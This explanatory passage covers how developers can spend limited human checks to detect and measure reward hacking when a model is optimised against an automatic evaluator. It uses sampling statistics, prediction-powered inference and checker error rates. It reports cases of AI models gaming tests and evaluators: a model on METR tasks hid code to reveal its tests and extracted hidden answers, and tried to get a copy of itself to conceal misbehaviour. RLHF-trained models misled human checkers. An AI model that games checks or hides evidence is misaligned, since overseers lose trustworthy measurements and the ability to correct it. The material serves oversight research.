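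A developer can also compare the evaluator's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading an output) on current proofs with those on base proofs. A large difference indicates that the evaluator is working on unfamiliar material, where its marks are less reliable. This comparison can detect strange outputs that nobody thought to describe in advance. But it also flags proofs that are unusual because they are good, and it can miss an exploit that produces activations similar to those of a sound proof.

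Monitors that use no true labels must make assumptions about the model's confidence or the quality of its automatic labels, and those assumptions may fail when they matter most. Zhang and colleagues compared one such monitor with two that used true labels, testing them on an image classifier as they made the images noisier. The error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor using both true and automatic labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and the one using only true labels did so at about step 800. The monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

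Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check the reasoning as well as the answer. If the reasoning includes a plan to exploit a fault in the grader, a person or another model can spot it before the exploit has much effect on average scores. This works only when the reasoning mentions the exploit. The flawed Olympiad proof in the study by Qu and colleagues was probably an honest mistake, and a model can't report an error it hasn't detected.

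### When cheating changes the measurement

A developer who detects exploits still has to decide how to count them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

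| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. The lowest figure depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as success.

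The same problem can reverse the measured trend during training. Suppose 60% of proofs at one checkpoint are sound and none are exploits. At the next, the mathematician reads 200 proofs and finds 90 sound, 60 openly flawed and 50 exploits. If she counts exploits as failures, the success rate has fallen to 45%. If she discards them, it is still 60%. If the developer accepts the marking model's verdict on them, it has risen to 70%. For monitoring, exploits should count as failures, and the developer should set that rule before seeing the results.

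METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had not trained the model against its written reasoning, so the model had less pressure to hide its intentions. OpenAI had also monitored internal use closely and shared the incidents it found. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice more serious problems too. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

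A developer who penalises every warning sign may lose this advantage. Training would then reward the policy for avoiding the signs, whether it gives up the exploits or hides them. In the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It adds that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle this question, which would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

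## Where should a limited number of checks be spent?

Suppose the mathematician can read 500 proofs in total. She can use her readings to train the marking model, to measure how often it is wrong, or to confirm winning proofs. The table shows roughly what 100 more readings would add to each use.

| Use of 100 more readings | Readings so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the marking model on random base proofs | 50,000 | The gain from optimisation grows by about 0.01% |
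| Measure a success rate near 50% | 100 | The margin of error falls from 9.8 to 6.9 points |
| Measure a success rate near 50% | 1,000 | The margin of error falls from 3.1 to 3.0 points |
| Confirm winners, if a tenth of each shortlist is sound | Any number | About ten more theorems have a confirmed proof |

The first row assumes that gains grow with √(log M), as they roughly did in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues.

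Confirming winners is the only use of checks that gives a steady return, so a developer who needs proofs of particular theorems should reserve checks for that first. A developer who plans to release a trained model has no list of winners to confirm, because users will ask for proofs that nobody has read, so she needs to spend checks on measurement instead. Training labels may be less wasteful than they look in this table, because a label on a well-chosen proof can be far more useful than one on a random proof.

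### Reading more of the high-scoring proofs

For measurement, the mathematician can do much better with stratified sampling than by reading proofs at random. The marking model has already scored every proof, so she can group them by score and sample each group separately.

Suppose exploits make up 20% of the proofs with the top 5% of marks, and 0.1% of the rest. The overall exploit rate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 1.095%

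If she reads 500 proofs at random, only about 25 will come from the top 5%, where most of the exploits are. Suppose she instead reads 200 from the top 5% and 300 from the rest, and finds 40 exploits in the top group and none in the rest. She has to weight each group by its share of all proofs, so her estimate of the overall exploit rate is 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, although 8% of the proofs she read were exploits.

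Each group adds to the variance of the estimate by

weight² × p(1 − p)/m

where p is the group's exploit rate and m is the number of readings from it. The table compares four ways to divide the 500 readings.

| Readings from the top 5% | Readings from the rest | Typical error in the overall rate | Random readings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 0.42 points | 605 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 points | 1,730 |
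| 200 | 300 | 0.22 points | 2,160 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.32 points | 1,080 |

The best split gives each group a number of readings proportional to its weight times √(p(1 − p)). This product is 0.020 for the top group and 0.030 for the rest, so the top group gets 200 readings and the rest get 300.

She doesn't know the exploit rate in either group in advance, and a wrong guess can waste readings. If exploits made up 2% of both groups, the same 500 readings would be only as informative as about 330 random ones.

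A precise estimate does not guarantee a safe upper limit. If the true rate in the rest is 0.1%, 300 readings from it will contain no exploits 74% of the time. When that happens, the usual margin-of-error formula treats the rate there as zero, but by the rule of three it could be as high as 1%, which would add almost a percentage point to the overall rate. Certifying a low rate therefore requires many readings from the rest, even if they are expected to contain no exploits.

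The best way to divide the checks also depends on the optimiser. The winner of a best-of-100 search comes from the top 5% of outputs by evaluator score about 99.4% of the time. If the developer plans to use only such winners, checks on the other 95% are almost useless.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests several sampling designs on existing collections of human judgements, including preferences between chatbot answers and verdicts on whether the evidence cited for an answer supported it. Each design could use the automatic score of every item but only a limited number of the human judgements, a quarter of them in the main comparisons. The researchers recommend starting with a simple method: group the items by automatic score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and take the weighted average. Sampling the groups unequally did better on some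 collections but increased the error on others, because people's judgements still varied on items where the automatic judge was confident.

A developer can use some of the checks in a pilot to decide where to use the rest, but this doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tested a cautious version that moved only part of the way from a split based on scores to the split suggested by the pilot. It reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight preference settings. For the question-answering systems, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

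Human preferences are rarely as lopsided as exploit rates, so proportional sampling helps more in those collections than in a search for rare exploits. In the example above, 500 readings are as informative as 605 random ones under proportional sampling, and as informative as 2,160 under the best split. Even a rough idea of where rare exploits are is therefore worth using, provided she still reads a good number of proofs from the rest.

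### Correcting many scores with a few readings

The scores can also improve an estimate after the mathematician has done her reading. The monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues, which corrected many automatic labels with a few true ones, is an example of prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced PPI in 2023. In its basic form,

estimate = average score of the unchecked proofs + average of (truth − score) for the checked proofs

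The second term in prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes the automatic judge's bias (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*). But a poor judge can make the estimate noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone, so later versions of PPI multiply each of the judge's scores by a weight λ. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that PPI's confidence intervals were reliable, while those of some earlier methods were reliable only under very strong assumptions.

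A short calculation gives the largest possible saving. If there are far more unchecked proofs than checked ones, almost all the noise comes from the checked proofs. Each of them contributes a variance of

Var(truth) − 2λ × Cov(truth, score) + λ² × Var(score)

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(truth, score)/Var(score), which leaves Var(truth) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between scores and truth. PPI can therefore reduce the number of checks needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

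| Correlation between scores and truth (ρ) | Largest saving |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.0-fold |
| 0.9 | 5.3-fold |

In practice the saving is smaller, partly because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few checks.

Optimisation usually lowers the correlation. Suppose the marking model passes or fails each proof, and half the proofs are sound both before and after training. During training, the policy learns to write unsound proofs that the marking model passes.

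| | Base policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs passed | 90% | 95% |
| Unsound proofs passed | 10% | 80% |
| All proofs passed | 50% | 87.5% |
| Correlation with the truth | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Plain checks that 100 checks with PPI are worth | 278 | 105 |

The marking model saves many human checks on the base policy but almost none on the optimised one. If best-of-n leaves only proofs with full marks, the marks don't vary, so PPI saves no checks.

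The correction must also come from the policy the developer wants to measure. On the base policy, the marking model's pass rate equals the true success rate, so the correction is zero. If the developer applied that correction to the optimised policy, she would estimate that 87.5% of its proofs are sound, when only 50% are.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes an alternative that estimates the judge's true and false positive rates on a small checked sample, then uses them to correct a test on a large unchecked one. It needs fresh checks for the same reason. In the simplest correction of this kind, the share of sound proofs is

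(pass rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

With the base policy's error rates and the optimised policy's pass rate, this gives (0.875 − 0.1)/0.8, or 97%.

Stratified sampling and PPI partly use the same information, so their savings do not multiply. In the earlier example with exploits in the top 5%, suppose the automatic verdict is whether a proof belongs to the top group. This verdict has a correlation of 0.42 with being an exploit, so PPI makes 500 random readings as precise as 605 without it. Proportional stratified sampling gave the same figure. Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap in real data. After they divided the items into ten score groups, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5%.

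Corrections are more useful when the groups are coarse, or when the judge's accuracy varies between subjects. Fisch and colleagues give the example of an automatic judge that can recognise the right capital of France but not a good way to cook a hamburger. Their method gives each subject its own weight, λ, so the judge's scores can count more in subjects where they are more accurate.

### What if the judge is no better than the system it judges?

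Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is close to the best a developer can do. If the truth and the evaluator's verdicts are both yes or no, and the checked outputs are a random sample, no unbiased method can reduce the number of checks needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.

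They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. Such a judge can at best halve the number of checks needed, however many outputs it scores.

A system with few failures shows why. Suppose it fails on 1% of problems, and the judge misgrades 1% of the system's answers. The most useful judge with that error rate flags every real failure and makes all its mistakes on sound answers. It flags 2% of the answers, and half of those are sound. The correlation is then 0.70, and the saving is just under twofold. If some of the judge's mistakes are missed failures, the saving is smaller.

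This limit matters a lot when exploits are rare. If 1% of a policy's proofs are exploits, a second model that looks for them must be right on more than 99% of proofs before this method could more than halve the mathematician's work. On hard theorems, where perhaps 20% of proofs are sound, the limit does not apply to the overall success rate, because a judge can easily be right more than 20% of the time.

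Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes/no verdicts, the saving was often well below twofold, and it exceeded twofold only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. Savings improved when the judge gave probabilities instead, but stayed below twofold for models that were stronger than the judge or only slightly weaker.

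A judge's rate of agreement with experts is not enough to tell how many human checks it will save. Suppose 90% of proofs are sound, a mathematician classifies them all correctly, and a judge passes 90% at random. The judge agrees with her on 82% of proofs and passes the right share overall, but its verdicts have zero correlation with hers.

A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the system can save more checks. Dorner and colleagues show that if it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on savings rises to fourfold. Such a judge is plausible for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The limit also assumes random sampling, so reading more of the high-scoring proofs could save more than fourfold in the earlier example.

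### Which outputs should the evaluator learn from?

Many comparisons teach an evaluator nothing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A person's preference between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is uninformative, while a preference between "positive" and "Neutral." is informative.

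One system selects informative pairs of answers to label. Its evaluator includes 100 small networks that start from different random values. The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requests a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. The evaluator and the policy are both updated after every 64 labels, so the next labels are for the current policy's answers.

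They compared this with the standard approach, which collects all the labels on the base policy's answers before training. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 labels achieved the same win rate as 200,000 under the standard approach. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) had reported a similar tenfold saving compared with 30,000 random queries, in experiments that improved only the evaluator.

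The saving in the newer experiment came from both the choice of pairs and the frequent updates. A version with frequent updates but randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the standard approach. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would eventually match a billion, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves far beyond their data.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, both supplied the labels and judged the final results, so the win rates cannot be used to tell whether the policy exploited that model's faults. A developer who used human labellers would also have to wait for their answers after every 64 prompts.

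Disagreement among the networks is a poor way to find exploits that fool all of them. The 100 networks share most of the evaluator's parameters, and if they all score the same bad proof too highly, they don't disagree about it, so the mathematician may never see it.

A reviewer is more likely to see an exploit if she labels proofs from the optimised policy. Suppose an exploit appears in one in 100,000 proofs from the base policy, but in 20% of proofs after a training run. If she reads 100 proofs from the optimised policy, she will find about 20 examples. She would have to read about two million proofs from the base policy to find as many.

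Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this approach over four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new evaluator on the labels and optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against it. In the most reliable version, they pooled the labels from all the rounds so far and restarted from the base policy each time.

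After the first round, true quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero on the gold model's scale. After four rounds, true quality stayed positive even at large divergences, partly because the last evaluator had four times as many labels. But an evaluator trained only on the latest 1,000 labels also did much better than the first evaluator, which had the same number of labels, so the source of the labels mattered as well as the quantity.

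Repeated labelling corrects errors only on the kinds of answer that earlier policies wrote. In every round, the evaluator's scores began to diverge from the gold model's again once the new policy had moved far enough. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Any fault in the gold model would also remain, because it produced all the labels.

The choice of which policy to train next also matters. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better evaluator. A developer who finds that a policy has learned an exploit should therefore discard that policy but keep the labels. Wolf and colleagues also found that, with small evaluators, averaging the evaluators from several rounds did no better than using the latest one.

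Fewer labels may also be needed if the evaluator has less to learn. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise and correct false claims, using labels from a larger model with web search. The classifiers cost about 90 times less to run than the larger model, and with their help the trained model made 58% fewer false claims. However, the saving is in running costs, and the labels were not human checks.

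### True answers in 1% of the prompts

A developer can also use checks during training, by giving the evaluator some true answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using the same model as its own evaluator. The model was given each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

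At first this worked almost as well as training with the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were full of empty assurances that the answer must be correct, or they repeated the final answer over and over.

Adding three other language models as evaluators and averaging the rewards did not prevent the collapse. The policy found solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. But accuracy remained stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the true answer, and declined slightly when only 1% did.

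Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few true answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may be another reason. The policy cannot tell which solutions the evaluator will compare with a true answer, so an exploit pays only if

(1 − c) × gain when unchecked > c × loss when checked

where c is the share of prompts with a true answer. Suppose the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 for a correct solution and 0.99 for an exploit. The exploit then gains log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095. If the true answer lowers its probability to one in 100,000, it loses about 11.4. With c = 1%, the average gain is 0.094 and the average loss is 0.114, so the exploit no longer pays. If the reward were the probability itself, the loss could never exceed 1 and the exploit would still pay.

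The marks in the running example are also limited. If an honest proof scores 5 and an exploit scores 7, the exploit gains two marks when nobody checks it and loses five when the mathematician checks it and gives it 0. She would have to check more than 2/7 of the proofs, or 29%, for exploits to score worse on average than honest proofs. For 1% to be enough, the developer would have to make each detected exploit lose at least 198 marks. Training algorithms that divide rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, would shrink such a penalty, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that division.

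This test used one small model and one dataset. Its checks also took unusually little work, because the dataset already contained the answers, and each answer was a single number that could be compared with every attempt at the problem. A proof has no stored answer to compare against, so a mathematician must read each attempt separately. The test used 96 prompts per training step and six attempts per prompt. At that rate, checking every attempt at 1% of the prompts for 1,000 steps would take about 5,800 readings.

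### Dividing 500 readings

Suppose the developer wants confirmed proofs of ten theorems and also a trained model with a certified exploit rate below 1%. She could divide the mathematician's 500 readings like this:

- 100 readings of proofs from a trial training run, to improve the marking model
- about 100 readings to confirm proofs of the ten theorems, if a tenth of each shortlist is sound
- 299 readings of proofs from the final model, after the developer has frozen it

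The mathematician will reject about 90 of the leading proofs before she has confirmed all ten theorems. The marking model scored those proofs highly, so her rejections are also valuable as training labels. They don't give a fair estimate of the exploit rate, because the proofs come from the top of the ranking and she stops reading each shortlist at the first sound proof.

The developer can also use readings from the final test as training labels after recording the result, but the retrained model will need a new test.

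She should read the 299 test proofs one at a time, in random order. One exploit is enough to fail the test, so she can stop at the first one she finds without making the test less reliable. If 5% of the model's proofs are exploits, she will find the first after about 20 readings on average, and the developer can use most of the remaining 279 readings to improve the marking model.

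## What if the checks themselves are wrong?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the mathematician's verdict is correct. But expert graders often disagree about a proof, so a checker must sometimes be wrong.

Some of a checker's mistakes are random, as when she is tired and misses a gap that she would have caught the next day. Others are blind spots, errors that she and her colleagues would miss every time, such as a false lemma that everyone in the field believes. Others are learned mistakes, which the optimiser has learned to cause by writing proofs that look right to readers like her.

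Having more people read each item reduces random mistakes. If each reader independently misses an exploit 20% of the time, a majority vote of three readers misses it about 10% of the time. Extra readers don't help with an error they all share. If a hundred readers all believe a false lemma, they will all pass a proof that depends on it.

Learned mistakes can get worse with more checks if the developer trains on the results. Suppose 20% of proofs are sound, and the mathematician approves all of these. She also approves 40% of the proofs with one well-hidden kind of gap, but almost no other flawed proofs. By the tilt rule, weak optimisation makes any kind of proof with above-average approval more common. Training on her verdicts will therefore make proofs with the hidden gap more common at first, even though she rejects most of them. More labels only make the evaluator match her approval rates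 more closely, including her 40% approval of these proofs.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose she reads only proofs with high marks, so each one is either sound or an exploit. The sensitivity of her check is the share of exploits she flags, and its specificity is the share of sound proofs she passes.

If a fraction p of the proofs are exploits, her sensitivity is s and she never flags a sound proof, the chance that m checks are all clean is

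(1 − sp)^m

If a checker catches a fraction s of exploits, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the exploit rate of about 3/(sm) after m clean checks, instead of 3/m. Catching only half of all exploits doubles the number of clean checks needed for a 1% limit, to 598. If she never catches some kind of exploit, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean checks can limit how common it is. Her average sensitivity can still be high. If there are ten equally common kinds and she always catches nine but never the tenth, it is 90%, but after training on her verdicts the tenth kind may be the only one left.

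Even more readings can be needed if the checker sometimes flags sound proofs. If she wrongly flags 2% of them, she will flag about six of 299 sound proofs on average, and her chance of flagging none is 0.24%. The developer must therefore allow some flags and look for more than false alarms would explain. If she also catches 80% of exploits, she will flag an average of 2.78% of proofs when 1% are exploits and 2% when none are. The developer needs about 2,500 readings to have an 80% chance of passing a system with no exploits and only a 5% chance of passing one in which 1% of proofs are exploits.

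Vets have the same problem when they certify that a region is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that gives both the number of animals to test and the number of positive results to allow. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* applies the idea to tapeworm infections, with 500 subjects and a target prevalence of 1%. One antibody test must produce fewer than 15 positives and another fewer than 8. The tests have the same assumed sensitivity, so the difference in limits comes from their specificity. Anyone who underestimates the specificity will allow too many positives and may declare an infected region free of disease.

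A developer can estimate a checker's sensitivity by planting known exploits among the outputs she reviews. If the checker finds 40 of 50, her estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. But planted exploits may be easier to spot than those the optimiser produces, and sensitivity can vary widely with the conditions in which it is measured. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for this cattle disease that had a sensitivity of 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials elsewhere.

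### Correcting an observed rate

If the developer knows both numbers, she can estimate the true exploit rate from the share of proofs that the mathematician flags. Flags come from exploits she catches and from sound proofs she misjudges, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

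Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses its use with language models as judges. The previous section's correction for an automatic judge's pass rate is the same formula applied to sound proofs.

Suppose the mathematician flags 3% of proofs, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The true rate of exploits is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. In 1,000 proofs, she has flagged about 20 sound proofs and ten of the 13 exploits.

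| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate when she flags 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 98% | 1.7% |
| 95% | 98% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 99% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 97% | 0% |
| 80% | 96% | −1.3% |

When exploits are rare, a one-point error in specificity matters more than a twenty-point error in sensitivity. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one point takes about 750 readings of proofs already known to be sound. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimated true rate takes a meaningless negative value when the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate. The flagged rate is also uncertain. If the 3% flagged rate comes from 1,000 readings, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about zero to 2.6%, even when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

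The correction is small when false positives and false negatives roughly cancel. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a classifier flagged 26.1% of add-on skills for AI agents as having security vulnerabilities. On 200 validated cases, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. The corrected rate was 26.5%.

The formula fails when a check never flags anything, because no correction can recover a defect rate from zero flags. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, together with its automatic quality gate. The gate passed every one of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It missed them because of how it was designed. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the scoring form had no category for most of the problems,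 and the gate did not use the scores in any case. Likewise, a mathematician whose form covers only clarity and correctness may notice that a proof answers the wrong question and have nowhere to record it.

The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured a model's accuracy on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and used the results to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Optimisation can break this assumption, as it did for the automatic judge in the previous section.

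### People misled by optimised answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people judged a language model's output before and after the model was trained on human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

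Rewards during training were automated. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and a general one trained on chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot had usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers compared people's verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after training.

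| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. The share of wrong programs that checkers caught fell from 70% to 52%, so a developer would need about 35% more clean checks to certify the same limit. The trained model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the tests people thought of. Carelessness does not explain the drop, since people spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the reading task, the trained model made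 up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the damage.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training setup was too unrealistic to show what ordinary RLHF does. The training code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded right. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly. In the programming task, the training code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

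Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they brought back the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators can't read everything either.

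The critique did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the task-specific reward model. It does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained, but it does raise doubt about how often normal training produces such models. The experiment is best read as a warning about evaluators that lack the evidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers can check for this problem before training.

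*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased several kinds of misleading language. On questions testing political neutrality, for example, vague "weasel words" increased by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. The paper measured these in the answers themselves, and more misleading language does not always mislead more readers.

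*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a possible remedy by labelling each training example with how strict its evaluator was, then asking the model for answers suited to a strict evaluator. The model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, down from 47.9%, while shuffled labels had no effect. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and the developer must know which evaluators are lenient.

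### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Stored tests contain human mistakes too, and a faulty test repeats its error every time it runs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Three expert engineers independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team confirmed any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

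| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests are one reason for repeated failure. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. Choosing problems this way also made it hard to find tests that accept wrong solutions, which are more dangerous for a developer worried about exploits. Such a test makes a problem look easy, so models usually "solve" the problem and the audit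 leaves it out.

Faulty tests also meant that a high score could partly reflect what a model remembered from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included remembered details from release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't mention. OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

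### When a larger model plays the truth

Experiments with a gold model have no human mistakes in their checks. Gao and colleagues even removed random mistakes by always labelling the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the evaluator, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the evaluator to capture fully. A larger gold model still does not reproduce the mistakes people make when they are tired or rushed.

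Gold-model experiments leave out the gap between labels and intentions. As an example of this gap, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In a gold-model experiment, an output that fools the gold model in this way counts as a success, and the curve of "true" quality keeps rising.

In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the flawed reward, which was passing the two simplest tests, but only 0.49 with true correctness. A gold model that perfectly imitated those people would also have correlated more strongly with the flawed reward than with correctness. When people do the labelling, estimates from gold-model experiments may therefore be too low for the number of labels needed and too high for the safe amount of optimisation.

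### Ways to strengthen a check

The obvious remedy is to give the mathematician more time. Experts without a time limit did establish the correct answers to the reading questions, but an additional 18 seconds per program was not enough. Tools help only if the optimiser has not learned to pass the tests people usually run with them. The students could run every program, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed all the students' tests.

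The effect of adding a second reader is easier to evaluate. The table starts from one reader with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. One column shows the results if readers make mistakes independently, and the next shows them if a tenth of exploits fool every reader.

| Flag a proof if | Sensitivity, independent mistakes | Sensitivity, shared blind spot | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it | 80% | 80% | 98% |
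| Either of two readers flags it | 96% | 89% | 96% |
| Both of two readers flag it | 64% | 71% | 99.96% |
| At least two of three readers flag it | 90% | 87% | 99.9% |

With the shared blind spot, adding more readers cannot raise sensitivity above 90%. A reader from another field, or a different method such as a formal proof, may help more than several similar colleagues.

To save time, the second reader can check only the proofs that the first has flagged. Zhang, Wang and Lei had a reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected defects, and 85 survived. This removes false alarms but cannot catch defects that the first reader missed.

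Critiques and suggestions from another model have produced mixed results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court cases that a party can win because the other side has not responded. Without help, reviewers were less accurate than the AI assistant on every legal requirement. When they used the assistant, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

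*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways to help people fact-check claims on which a model had low confidence. People alone were right 69.3% of the time and the model 60%. When people saw the model's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence, they relied on it too much. Seeing a debate between models, or search results alone, made little difference, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. The most likely reason these results differ from the court cases is that the assistant in those cases was better than the people it advised.

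In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of people shown a wrong suggestion adopted it. This did not happen when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers. Prompting people to think harder does not reliably help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people judged AI-written plans and drafts more accurately after "what if" questions than with no prompt, but less accurately after questions about assumptions.

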